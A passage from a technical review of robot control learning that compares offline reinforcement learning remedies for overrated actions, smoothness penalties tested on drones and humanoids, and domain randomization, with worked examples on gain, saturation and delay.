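With λ = 1, the policy outputs 0.75. With λ = 4, the formula gives 1.2, which exceeds the limit, so the command is 1. Any λ above about 2.7 saturates the motor. The imitation term works like the action penalty c·a², except that it pulls the command toward the recorded one instead of toward zero.

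A fixed λ would give the critic more influence in tasks with larger rewards, because the critic's values depend on the scale of the rewards. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of the critic's values. If every estimate becomes ten times larger, λ falls to a tenth of its previous value and the command doesn't change. In the example, the critic's slope would have to reach 32 percent of its average value per unit of command to push the policy from 0.6 to the limit. Replacing 2.5 with 2 or 3 made almost no difference in their tests, while 1 or 4 lowered performance on some tasks.

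The imitation term can pull the policy toward an action that isn't in the data. If an operator avoided an obstacle by steering at −0.8 half the time and +0.8 the other half, the term pulls the command toward the average, zero, which steers the machine into the obstacle.

### Changing what the critic learns

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the policy free and lowers the estimates instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add this term to the critic's training loss:

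α·( log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ).

The sum runs over all possible commands a′, a is the recorded command, and α sets the strength. The logarithm is close to the highest estimate in the state, so the term is large when some other command has a higher estimate than the recorded one.

With only two commands, a recorded one estimated at 10 and an untried one estimated at 12, the term pushes the untried command's value down with a strength of 0.88α and the recorded one's up with the same strength. The recorded command also has a Bellman target, which limits how far its value can rise, but the untried command has no target to hold its value up. Once the untried command's estimate has dropped to 8, the push weakens to 0.12α. Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the method underestimates the learned policy's average value, but this guarantee doesn't extend to every individual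 command.

Layer normalization changes how the critic extrapolates. For the signals h in a hidden layer, it computes

(h − mean of h) / standard deviation of h,

followed by a learned rescaling. However large the input, the signals that reach the next layer have about the same overall size, so the output levels off far from the data. Yue and colleagues found that this kept SEEM low and the values stable without a constraint on the policy. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to restrain a network, did not prevent divergence.

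Layer normalization can stop the value estimates from exploding while the policy continues to prefer extreme actions. In the table of action sizes, the highest-rated actions with layer normalization were still at 0.94 to 0.99 of the maximum. An estimate that levels off can still be higher at the action limit than at the recorded actions.

PARS, the method proposed in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, tries to make the estimate fall outside the data. It starts from TD3+BC with layer normalization and multiplies all rewards by a large constant c. The critic then has to represent small differences between actions more finely, so updates at recorded actions raise the values of distant ones less. PARS also penalizes commands that no motor could execute. Its critic minimizes

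(Q(s, a) − y)² + α·(Q(s, a°) − Q_min)²,

where a° is an impossible command, at least 100 or 1,000 times the allowed maximum depending on the setting, and Q_min = c·r_min/(1 − γ) is the return from receiving the worst reward, r_min, forever.

With c = 1, a worst reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, Q_min is −100. If the critic values the recorded command 0.6 at 50 and its estimate falls in a straight line to −100 at a command of 100, the estimate at the limit is 49.4. The drop is tiny, but it makes the slope negative, and the sign of the slope determines where the maximum lies. Penalizing impossible commands closer to the allowed range gave worse results, probably because it also distorted the estimates for possible ones.

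### How well the remedies work

On the D4RL scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In CQL's first tests, it outperformed earlier methods most when the data mixed random and expert behaviour. On three such datasets, CQL scored 93, 91 and 111, while ordinary SAC scored 53, 1 and 6, and imitation scored no more than 10. On data from a single policy, CQL was at best slightly ahead of earlier methods.

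Fujimoto and Gu compared TD3+BC, CQL and imitation on 15 walking and running datasets. The average scores were 65 for TD3+BC, 51 for CQL and 40 for imitation. They ran CQL with its developers' code, which is known to give lower scores than the original paper reported, so TD3+BC's lead over CQL is less certain than the lead both methods have over imitation. Training took 39 minutes for TD3+BC and more than four hours for CQL.

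In a 2025 comparison, PARS had the highest average of the eleven methods tested in each of three groups of tasks. The other methods included ReBRAC, from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which adds several later design choices to TD3+BC.

| Method | Maze navigation | Robot hand | Walking and running |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 20.5 | 64.7 | 58.2 |
| CQL | 40.8 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
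| ReBRAC | 60.6 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| PARS | 81.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

PARS's developers made the comparison themselves, taking most of the other methods' scores from earlier papers and trying about ten combinations of settings for their own. They also used four to ten critics, partly because the penalty on impossible commands doesn't correct errors in the gaps between recorded commands. PARS's lead in the mazes is too large for these details to explain easily, but in walking and running it is only a point ahead of another method that relies on many critics. TD3+BC remains a common reference point, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches it as a simple and strong baseline.

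Layer normalization helps most when data are scarce. When Yue and colleagues kept only 1 percent of the recorded steps from nine walking and running datasets, the values diverged in every method they tried, including CQL and TD3+BC. Adding layer normalization to the critic raised CQL's total score over the nine tasks from 50 to 300, and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. With the full datasets, the change made little difference.

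All of these scores measure returns, and a higher return doesn't show that the commands became less extreme. The experiments establish that the remedies reduce the damage from overrated actions. To find out whether the finished policies saturate less often than ordinary ones, researchers would need to count saturated actions separately.

### When the constraint is too strong

A policy trained to stay close to poor data will also perform poorly. Yue and colleagues showed this on a large maze with Diffusion-QL, a method that combines a critic with an imitation term. With a weak imitation term, the policy did fairly well at first, but then the critic's value estimates diverged and the policy's score fell to zero. With a term twenty times as strong, the estimates stayed stable, but the policy never solved the maze because most of the recorded attempts were bad. The weak term worked once they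 added layer normalization to the critic.

CQL has a similar cost. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that its performance on two mixed datasets dropped as the share of random data increased. The form of CQL's penalty suggests why. In a simplified setting, Kumar and colleagues showed that CQL maximizes the return predicted from the data minus a multiple of

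D = Σ π(a|s)·( π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 ),

where β(a|s) is the share of action a among the recorded actions in state s. If a policy always chooses one action, D is 1/β − 1. That is 1 when the action makes up half of the recorded ones, but 19 when it makes up a twentieth. So the rarer the good action is among bad ones, the more CQL discourages it, even though the data contain it.

This caution can also make a physical machine less safe. If the arm's operator never sent a command beyond 0.3, a conservative method keeps the policy near that range even in a recorded state where the arm is swinging away fast and needs full braking. The log has no examples of full braking, so the method treats it like any other untried command. An ordinary critic might rate full braking highly, but only by extrapolating, and it could just as easily give a high rating to full torque in the wrong direction.

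### States the data do not contain

TD3+BC compares the policy's command with the recorded one, so it can do this only in recorded states. CQL and PARS also adjust their estimates only in recorded states, even for impossible commands. None of these remedies directly determines what the policy does in an unseen state.

Offline training avoids evaluating the critic in unseen states only if the recordings are complete. In an unbroken log, the next state s′ is also the starting state of the following entry, so the critic learns the value of at least one action there. When Yue and colleagues kept a random 1 percent of the steps, most next states lost their following entry, so the target used states in which the critic had learned nothing directly. This is probably one reason even conservative methods diverged in that test, and it matters for medical records and other data with gaps.

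The remedies might still affect unseen states indirectly. In the TD3+BC example with λ = 1, the imitation term stops training from pushing the raw output up indefinitely, just as copying a moderate command does. The policy should therefore extrapolate less steeply outside the data, but none of these experiments measured this effect.

TD3+BC also divides each state reading by its standard deviation, which could have the opposite effect because it magnifies any later change in a reading that barely varied in the dataset. This normalization improved scores on many D4RL tasks, but those tasks use the same simulator for training and testing, so they wouldn't reveal the problem.

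Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the average. Policies trained by trial and error varied little between episodes, but all the offline ones varied greatly, including TD3+BC, whose policy adds no randomness to its commands. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that small differences sometimes lead the policy into states the data never covered, where it generalizes badly. They couldn't solve this problem, and they did not record whether the commands in the bad episodes were extreme.

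Mao and colleagues address unseen states directly with a method called SCAS, which adds a training term that favours actions leading from unfamiliar states back to recorded ones, especially high-value ones. They compared the states that trained policies visited with the states in the dataset. The SCAS policy stayed almost entirely within the data and rarely visited its low-value states.

The same term also kept the value estimates from diverging, without a separate penalty on unseen actions. Two earlier methods for correcting unseen states, SDC and OSR, diverged early in training without their usual CQL penalty. A plausible reason the term does both is that an action that reliably leads back to recorded states is less likely to be unsupported by the data.

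A policy that stays within the data reaches fewer unseen states through its own mistakes. A person can still push the machine into one, though, and the comparison of visited states doesn't measure how large the policy's commands would be as it returned to states in the data.

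## Smoothness penalties tested on drones and humanoid robots

Conservative offline methods change which commands a policy prefers, while a smoothness penalty limits how sharply the command changes. The penalty is a term in the training loss that makes the policy give similar commands for similar or successive states, so it acts on the policy's gain. Researchers have tried such penalties on real drones, robot arms, four-legged robots and humanoids, where they could measure motor current and shaking directly.

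### A task with an obvious answer

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, started with a task that has no inertia, delay or noise. A number c has to follow a goal g. The policy receives the error, s = g − c, and its command a changes the number directly:

c_next = c + a.

The ideal command a equals the error s, which removes the whole error in one step, so a graph of the ideal command against error is a straight line. The policies that the team trained with TD3 were closer to a switch, with one value for positive errors and another for negative errors, and the other algorithms they tried behaved similarly. If the error is 0.2 and the policy commands 0.9, the new error is −0.7, so the next command has the opposite sign and the error keeps alternating between positive and negative.

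Optimal control theory doesn't justify this switching. Full force moved the one-kilogram mass fastest because the force first had to build up speed and then remove it, but here any command larger than the error overshoots. Unfamiliar states probably don't explain the switching either, since the task has a single state variable that training can easily cover. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the policies start to oscillate early in training and then get stuck in a local minimum.

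### Comparing commands at neighbouring states

Their remedy, CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), subtracts two terms from the usual training objective J:

J − λ_T·‖π(s_t) − π(s_t+1)‖ − λ_S·‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖.

The temporal term, with weight λ_T, compares the policy's command in one state with its command in the next. The spatial term, with weight λ_S, compares the first state's command with the command at s̄, a copy of that state with random noise added, usually about as much as the sensors produce. Both terms have exact derivatives with respect to the policy's weights, whereas a penalty in the reward affects the policy only through estimates of the return.

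If the noise has a standard deviation of half a degree, it changes the command of the arm policy a = −tanh(kx) at the target by about 0.5 on average when k = 100, compared with 0.014 when k = 2. The spatial term therefore pushes k down. Ten degrees off target, however, the policy with k = 100 commands full torque with or without the noise, so its penalty is zero, while the policy with k = 2 still has a penalty of about 0.012. The term penalizes switching between the limits but not staying at one. Saturation can still fall as a side effect, because a smaller k makes the command reach the limit further from the target.

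### Flight tests

Neuroflight is flight-control software that uses a neural network to keep a small drone turning at the speeds its pilot requests. Its developers had designed an elaborate reward to encourage smooth control, but many of the trained networks oscillated so much that the motors overheated or the drone couldn't fly, and only a handful were usable. Mysore and colleagues compared the best one with networks trained with CAPS on the same drone.

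In the table below, the error is the average difference between requested and actual turning speed, in degrees per second. The roughness score is the average of amplitude times frequency across the frequencies in the motor commands, so large, fast oscillations raise it most, and a motor at constant full power would score zero.

| Controller | Error, simulation | Error, flight | Current, flight | Roughness, simulation | Roughness, flight |
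|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (PID) | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 A | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 A | 3.23 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 11.36 | 7.82 | 7.59 A | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 16.66 | 14.85 | 4.59 A | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| Both terms (CAPS) | 9.26 | 9.28 | 4.86 A | 0.021 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the current by 79 percent relative to Neuroflight, but the tracking error rose from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second. Mysore and colleagues considered an error below 10 acceptable for flight. All ten networks they trained with CAPS could fly.

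The two controllers differed in more than the penalty. The CAPS networks had a simpler reward, based on tracking error and a minimum thrust, and the Neuroflight entry is a single network. The team didn't fly a network trained with the simple reward and no penalty, which they expected to be unsafe. They tested that setup in simulation, where CAPS tracked about as well as the unpenalized network and kept peak motor use below 20 percent.

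Neuroflight's best network already had a roughness of 3.23 in simulation, which rose only to 4.30 in flight. Most of its oscillation was therefore present under training conditions, although Mysore and colleagues suspect that Neuroflight's networks had fitted the simulator too closely. Moving from simulation to flight mattered more for the network trained with the temporal term alone, whose roughness rose twentyfold, compared with about eightfold for CAPS. With the spatial term alone, the commands settled into narrow bands and the drone tracked poorly.

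### Filters added after training

A simpler idea is to leave the policy unchanged and smooth its commands with a filter. Mysore and colleagues tried this on the one-dimensional task, using a well-trained network and filters they had tuned on a conventional controller. The median and exponential moving average filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation. A finite impulse response filter, which outputs a weighted sum of recent commands, caused a complete loss of control.

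A plain average, the simplest filter of this kind, shows how that can happen. Suppose the policy is the ideal one, a = s. If the filter averages the policy's last four commands, the error swings back and forth around zero, but the swings shrink. If it averages the last five, each swing is slightly larger than the one before. The filter delays the correction, so the number keeps moving in response to an old error after passing the goal.

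Mysore and colleagues argue that networks handle filters worse than conventional controllers because networks fit the dynamics they trained with. Based on the arithmetic, the cause seems more general, since a hand-written rule a = s would fail in the same way. Both controllers are correct for a system without the filter.

Training with the filter in place should avoid this mismatch, but the filter's output depends on earlier commands, so the policy also needs some history as input. Mysore and colleagues found that the networks failed to learn without this history, and even with it they had some success only on simple tasks, not on the drone. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) nonetheless describes filtering as effective and common in robotics, but warns that it can make the policy's raw commands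 oscillate more.

### Penalizing the slope

Instead of comparing pairs of states, a training program can penalize the policy's slope directly. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, maximize

J − λ·E[ ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖² ],

where ∇ₛ is the derivative with respect to the observed state. For a single motor, suppose the policy draws its command from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and a fixed standard deviation σ. The expected value at a given state is then

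‖∇μ(s)‖² / σ²,

which is the squared gain divided by the variance of the exploration noise. If σ is 0.2, a gain of 2 gives 100 and a gain of 4 gives 400, before multiplying by λ.

Chen and colleagues' "Lipschitz-constrained" method constrains the policy's average slope over the states it visits. They started from a limit on the largest slope over all states, which would have bounded the gain everywhere, as the name suggests, but computing that maximum is intractable. With an average, a steep switching band can remain if the policy rarely enters it.

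Researchers trained walking policies in simulation and compared several methods. Jitter is the third derivative of the commands with respect to time, and the return measures how well the robot follows the requested velocity.

| Training method | Jitter | Energy use | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.2 | 42.7 | 28.9 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.9 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.7 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
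| Slope penalty, λ = 0.001 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Slope penalty, λ = 0.002 | 3.2 | 24.6 | 26.0 |
| Slope penalty, λ = 0.005 | 2.1 | 26.2 | 23.9 |
| Slope penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 16.1 |

Even the weakest slope penalty removed more than 90 percent of the jitter. The strongest removed nearly all of it but made the robot sluggish, with average joint speed falling to about a quarter of its value at λ = 0.002. The filter, which was active during training here, also greatly reduced jitter, so the loss of control in the one-dimensional task doesn't rule filters out.

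The policy receives past observations as well as the current one. When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty only to the current observation, jitter rose from 3.2 to 7.2, because the command could still change abruptly in response to past ones.

Policies trained with λ = 0.002 controlled walking on four real humanoids: the Fourier GR1T1 and GR1T2, the Unitree H1 and the 85-centimetre Berkeley Humanoid. Jitter was almost the same on smooth, soft and rough ground, and the robots recovered from pushes. The team did not run an unsmoothed policy on the hardware, so these trials don't show how much the penalty contributed.

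### Limiting the whole network

*Spectral normalization* limits the slope in every possible state. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. Neither the layers nor the ReLU units between them can then enlarge the difference between two inputs, so the output never changes by more than the input does. Multiplying the last layer by a coefficient sets the limit for the whole network. With a coefficient of 0.5, the output changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance between two states.

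Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, used spectral normalization in a policy that controls the leg torques of TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid. In simulation, the average change in torque from one step to the next was 27.4 without smoothing, 18.3 with penalties in the reward, 9.8 with Chen and colleagues' slope penalty and 9.3 with spectral normalization at a coefficient of 0.2. Coefficients of 0.5 and 1.0 gave 19.5 and 21.3, and with 0.1 the robot failed to learn. Spectral normalization used 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 19 for the slope penalty, which left room for more simulated robots.

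On the real robot, the policy without smoothing vibrated and could not walk, although it had the lowest tracking error of these four methods in simulation. With either of the two methods that limit slope, the robot walked steadily without visible vibration. For forward walking, torque changed less than half as much with spectral normalization as with the slope penalty (7.4 against 16.3), but the squared tracking error was twice as high. Shin and colleagues add that they could not always tell from measurements in simulation which policies would vibrate on the hardware.

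A single limit for all states may be too strict in some and too loose in others. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, attribute fluctuating commands to a high Lipschitz constant and make that constant adjustable within the network. In the version that Christmann and colleagues tested, the output is

K(s)·f(s) / (‖∇f(s)‖ + ε),

where f is an ordinary network, K is a small second network and ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by the slope of f roughly cancels it, so K determines how steep the response may be in each state.

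Christmann and colleagues compared seven smoothing methods on eight simulated tasks, with nine training runs each. They recommend combining LipsNet with L2C2, a penalty on differences between nearby states, and report that this made control 26.8 percent smoother than no smoothing while reducing the return by 2.8 percent at worst. Those figures exclude two tasks where results varied widely: the return fell from 170 to −281 for landing a simulated spacecraft and doubled for the four-legged Ant.

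### Which states count as neighbours

CAPS compares the current state with noisy copies that the machine might never encounter. Several later methods choose their comparison states from recorded motion instead. L2C2, which Taisuke Kobayashi introduced in 2022, picks points within a box around the current state, with each side scaled to how much the corresponding reading changes in one step.

The original version had little effect. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, trace this to three details:

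- Closer points were supposed to get more weight, with distance measured by the reading that moved furthest. With 48 readings, at least one nearly always lands close to the edge of its range, so almost every point got close to the minimum weight.
- The measure of difference between two command distributions levels off at 1, so the training signal vanished where the commands differed most.
- The program averaged the penalty over all sampled states, which gave no priority to the few where the policy was steepest.

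The redesigned penalty weights the points differently, uses a measure with no upper limit and gives more weight to the largest differences. On three benchmark tasks with two algorithms, it gave smoother control in every case and a higher return in all but one. In several cases, though, the commands became larger as well as smoother.

Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, use the states that could have followed the previous state. Their method, ASAP, trains an extra output to predict the next command and penalizes the difference between that prediction and the policy's actual command. It also penalizes the second difference,

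a_t+1 − 2a_t + a_t−1,

divided by a measure of the net change over the two steps. Commands of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 have a second difference of zero, while 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3 have one of 1.2. A steady ramp is therefore free, which leaves the policy room to make large changes as long as it doesn't reverse them. With PPO, ASAP lowered the roughness score by 43 percent on average over six tasks.

Earlier researchers had assumed that temporal penalties couldn't make a policy less sensitive to sensor noise. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that they can. Suppose states u and v can both lead to the same next state. If the command at u and the command at v each differ from the command in that next state by at most 0.1, they can't differ from each other by more than 0.2. Averaged over the states that training visits,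 this becomes

L_S ≤ 2·L_T.

L_T is the mean squared difference between successive commands, and L_S is the mean squared difference between the commands at two randomly chosen states that lead to the same next state.

The inequality holds for any policy, but it reduces sensitivity to noise only if nearby states often share possible next states. Ahn and colleagues tested this with CATS, which uses a single temporal penalty and steadily raises its weight from zero during training. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they grouped states that had led to almost the same next state. The mean squared difference between commands within these groups was 0.384 with ordinary PPO and 0.006 with CATS. Policies trained with CATS were about as sensitive to noisy readings as those trained with several spatial methods, except on a lander task under SAC.

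They also compared CATS with earlier methods, including LipsNet++, a successor to LipsNet. Each cell gives the return, then the roughness score.

| Method | Ant, PPO | Ant, SAC | Hopper, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1,411 / 1.46 | 3,656 / 2.29 | 2,658 / 1.16 |
| CAPS | 1,873 / 1.22 | 3,482 / 2.26 | 2,440 / 0.47 |
| L2C2 (original) | 1,262 / 1.52 | 2,927 / 2.28 | 2,704 / 1.50 |
| ASAP | 2,807 / 1.11 | 3,588 / 1.38 | 2,780 / 0.44 |
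| LipsNet++ | 2,297 / 0.27 | 4,283 / 2.26 | 1,878 / 0.54 |
| CATS | 2,973 / 0.13 | 4,251 / 0.56 | 3,002 / 0.22 |

CATS had the lowest roughness in all three columns and kept or improved the return. Part of its lead may come from tuning, since the team tuned CATS and LipsNet++ for these tests but took the settings for the other methods from Kwak and Hwang. Applying the full penalty from the start, instead of increasing it gradually, reduced the return on Ant with SAC from 4,251 to 2,572, probably because the policy had less freedom to learn a fast gait.

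### Smoothness as a limit

A policy trained with a smoothness penalty can still move roughly if that earns enough extra reward. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) instead sets limits in physical units for a Unitree G1 humanoid. Joint acceleration may reach 600 radians per second squared in the legs and waist but only 20 in the arms, because the legs have to absorb shocks while the arms should stay steady. Torque, joint speed and the rate at which commands change have similar pairs of limits.

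Their method, DeCap, enforces the limits by discounting future reward, as if the attempt might end at that step. The discount starts at 70 percent of a limit. For a quantity q with limit ε, it is

δ = p·(1 − (1 − u)²), with u = (q/ε − 0.7) / 0.3,

until q reaches the limit, and it grows further beyond that. The constant p is 0.5 for the arms and 0.25 for the legs and waist. An arm joint at 85 percent of its limit has u = 0.5 and δ = 0.375, so all later rewards count 37.5 percent less.

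The team then counted how often at least one joint exceeded a limit in simulation. In the table, κ is the exponent in the formula for δ, and the standard version uses κ = 2. Tracking error is in metres per second.

| Method | Acceleration, arms | Acceleration, legs | Command rate, arms | Command rate, legs | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic penalty on command changes | 7.90% | 5.10% | 6.20% | 6.80% | 0.28 |
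| Lipschitz-constrained policy | 0.92% | 2.09% | 1.24% | 1.26% | 0.28 |
| Stronger smoothness rewards | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.18% | 0.31% | 0.30 |
| DeCap, κ = 2 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.30 |
| DeCap, κ = 6 | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.38 |

DeCap had the fewest violations, which is unsurprising because it was the only method trained against exactly these limits. Well-chosen smoothness rewards came close and did better than the Lipschitz-constrained policy. Those two methods performed about equally in Chen and colleagues' own tests, so the ranking depends on the robot and the tuning. DeCap still broke the limits occasionally, so training with its constraints doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will obey them.

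On the real G1, DeCap reduced arm-joint acceleration from 3.82 with smoothness rewards to 1.75, while leg acceleration changed little. The robot also carried a 1.2-kilogram weight in one hand, which it had never done in training. It needed no help on any terrain with the DeCap policy, but an operator had to step in to keep it stable with the baseline policy.

### Smoothness against quick reactions

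Limiting gain also limits how strongly a machine can respond to a sudden change. For example, if an arm's command is zero at rest and can change by at most 0.5 per radian, where a command of 1 is full torque, then a push that moves the arm 30 degrees can produce a response of at most 26 percent of full torque.

Smoothing worsened task performance in several experiments. The drone tracked its pilot's requests less accurately with CAPS, and tightening DeCap raised the humanoid's tracking error from 0.30 to 0.38 metres per second. With the redesigned L2C2, stronger smoothing slowed the simulated Ant, whose task is to run as fast as possible. Kwak and Hwang's method lowered the return on Hopper from 2,902 to 2,691, and they suggest that it smoothed too much in phases that require rapid changes. The loss was most extreme when Christmann and colleagues applied spectral normalization to only the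 last layer of a policy for a simulated robot hand. The roughness score fell from 1.82 to 0.09, but the return also fell, from 5,025 to 166.

Other experiments found that smoother policies performed better. Kobayashi and Yamanaka trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to follow velocity commands. Over ten trials on the real robot, the policy with the redesigned L2C2 tracked the commands about as well as the ordinary policy and used less energy. They then removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed. The ordinary policy lost its balance and fell, while the smoother one stayed up. This second test was a video demonstration with no count of trials, but it contradicts the idea that smoothing always makes a robot worse at handling sudden changes.

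Ahn and colleagues tested a real Franka arm that had to move its hand near a target and keep it there for a second. In simulation, ordinary PPO stayed within 10 centimetres every time. On the real arm, it did so for 3 of 36 targets, compared with 18 for CAPS and 26 for CATS. With a limit of 5 centimetres, PPO succeeded on 1 target, CAPS on none and CATS on 6. PPO's commands oscillated more on the real arm than in simulation and kept moving the hand away from the target.

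The difference between simulation and hardware helps explain the conflicting results. A simulated motor executes abrupt commands almost perfectly, so limiting them only restricts the policy, unless the limit also helps it learn. On hardware, motors lag and sensor readings are noisy, and a policy whose actions change sharply with small changes in its input turns both into oscillation. A moderate penalty removes these harmful responses, but a very strong one also removes responses the robot needs.

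### Beyond the training states

CAPS, L2C2, ASAP, CATS and the slope penalty all measure smoothness at or near states that the policy visits, so they don't directly control the slope anywhere else. A gentler slope at the edge of the data probably continues outward, but actions can still saturate far enough from the data.

Only some of these methods shrink the weight on a reading that never changed during training, like the arm's tilt, whose weight kept its random starting value. The slope penalty does, because it includes the derivative with respect to tilt even if the tilt is always zero. The noise in CAPS does too, provided it covers the tilt reading. A temporal penalty doesn't, because the tilt is the same in successive states, and neither does L2C2, because its box has no width in the tilt direction.

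Tests with artificial noise can miss the problem. Ahn and colleagues scaled the noise on each reading to how much that reading normally varied. This is sensible for comparing sensors, but a reading that never varied would get no noise.

Spectral normalization does cover unvisited states. If the coefficient is 0.5 and the command is 0.3 in a visited state, then half a unit away the command must lie between 0.05 and 0.55. But the guarantee weakens with distance. Ten units away, the command can change by up to 5, and since its full range is only −1 to +1, it could be at either extreme. Even a coefficient of 0.2, which worked best on TOCABI, permits a change of 2 at that distance, which is the width of the whole range. Normalized inputs can easily move this far. In the earlier example, the sagging battery voltage moved one input by 50 units. Spectral normalization therefore prevents abrupt changes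 between neighbouring states everywhere, but it doesn't prevent saturation in states far from the visited ones.

LipsNet's limit is less certain outside the data. The network K that sets it is itself extrapolating there, and training never checked its output.

Christmann and colleagues made one of the few direct observations of real robots in states this unusual. When they lifted their four-legged robot off the ground or turned it over, ordinary policies tended to produce sudden bursts of fast oscillation. With the policy that combined LipsNet and L2C2, the robot stopped moving until it was upright on the ground again. They did not count the trials or report the size of the commands, so the observation is better evidence for high gain in unfamiliar states than for saturation.

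## Domain randomization and its limits

A smoothness penalty lowers a policy's gain by penalizing high gain directly. Domain randomization trains the policy in simulators whose physics, delays and noise vary at random. This can lower the gain without a smoothness penalty, because a policy that responds too strongly fails in some of the simulators.

*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the robot maker Figure, describes the usual procedure for domain randomization. Thousands of simulated humanoids run in parallel, each with its own physical parameters, and a single network learns to control them all. Training therefore maximizes the average return over the simulators. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with robust control, which guards against uncertainty more strictly and can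 therefore be overly conservative.

Randomization brings more states into the training distribution. An arm with random friction and occasional pushes overshoots, stalls and swings to angles that an arm in a single exact simulator never reaches, so training corrects the policy's commands in those states. Randomization also varies readings that would otherwise stay constant, such as the tilt of the arm's base, so training can correct the weights on them.

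Domain randomization also affects the policy's gain, even in states that every simulator visits. A policy that is too sensitive for one simulator gets a lower return there, so training favours gains that work in all of them.

*Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) gives some evidence that coverage matters. With full randomization, a simulated car completed 75 percent of its drifting trials under difficult conditions. It completed 46 percent without random starting states, but still completed 73 percent without random tyre properties.

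### The same gain with and without a delay

The effect on gain is easiest to see in the one-dimensional task from Mysore and colleagues, where each command changes a number directly. Let e be the error that remains, and let the policy remove k times the error at each step. Then

e_t+1 = (1 − k)·e_t.

The error shrinks if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so any k between 0 and 2 works. With k = 1, the error disappears in one step. With k = 1.5, it changes sign and halves at every step: 1, −0.5, 0.25, and so on.

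Now suppose the real machine's readings arrive one step late. The policy responds to the previous error, so

e_t+1 = e_t − k·e_t−1.

Trying a solution of the form e_t = zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0. If k is above 0.25, both solutions are complex numbers of size √k, which means that the error oscillates and its swings change by a factor of about √k per step. They shrink only if k is below 1. (For k between 0 and 0.25, the error shrinks without oscillating.)

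A policy with k = 1.5 therefore succeeds in the exact simulator and fails on the delayed machine. After a sudden error of 1, the errors run 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.6, and the swings grow by about 22 percent per step. If the machine limits commands to a size of 1, the growth stops, but the commands settle into a repeating cycle of two full pushes one way, a zero, two full pushes the other way, and another zero. The policy then saturates in two steps out of three, whereas in the exact simulator it saturates only when the error is larger than 0.67.

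If training uses both versions equally often and minimizes the average squared error, summed over a long attempt, the best gain is about 0.54. Even if only one simulator in a hundred has the delay, the best gain is about 0.85, because the summed error in that simulator grows without bound as k approaches 1. A designer who cared only about the worst case would choose about 0.47, however rare the delay.

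The lower gain makes the policy slower on a machine without the delay. With k = 0.54, 46 percent of the error remains after one step, whereas k = 1 would remove all of it. The policy also tolerates slightly more delay than it trained with. The limit on k is about 0.62 for a delay of two steps and 0.45 for three, so a gain of 0.54 works with a delay of two steps but not three.

This example leaves out inertia, which can make a machine less sensitive to delays. In simulation, Seyde and colleagues' bang-bang policies still worked with delays of six steps. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports that sending commands less often also reduces oscillation on real robots. The joints have time to settle before the next command, so the policy has fewer chances to react to brief, unfamiliar readings and amplify them.

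### When a low gain is also a failure

Randomization doesn't always favour gentle policies. A bicycle or a humanoid falls over if its controller responds too weakly. Suppose the error grows by half at each step when nothing corrects it, and b is the strength of the motor:

e_t+1 = (1.5 − b·k)·e_t.

The error shrinks only if the motor strength b times the gain k is between 0.5 and 2.5. If b varies from 1 to 4 across the simulators, k must be between 0.5 and 0.625. If b varies from 1 to 6, no single gain works, because the weakest motor needs k above 0.5 and the strongest needs k below 0.42.

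*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) reports that a controller with a short memory can sometimes stabilize a whole set of machines that no single memoryless linear controller can. Such a controller can use the effects of its recent commands to infer whether a motor is weak or strong, and adjust its commands accordingly.

### What happened on real machines

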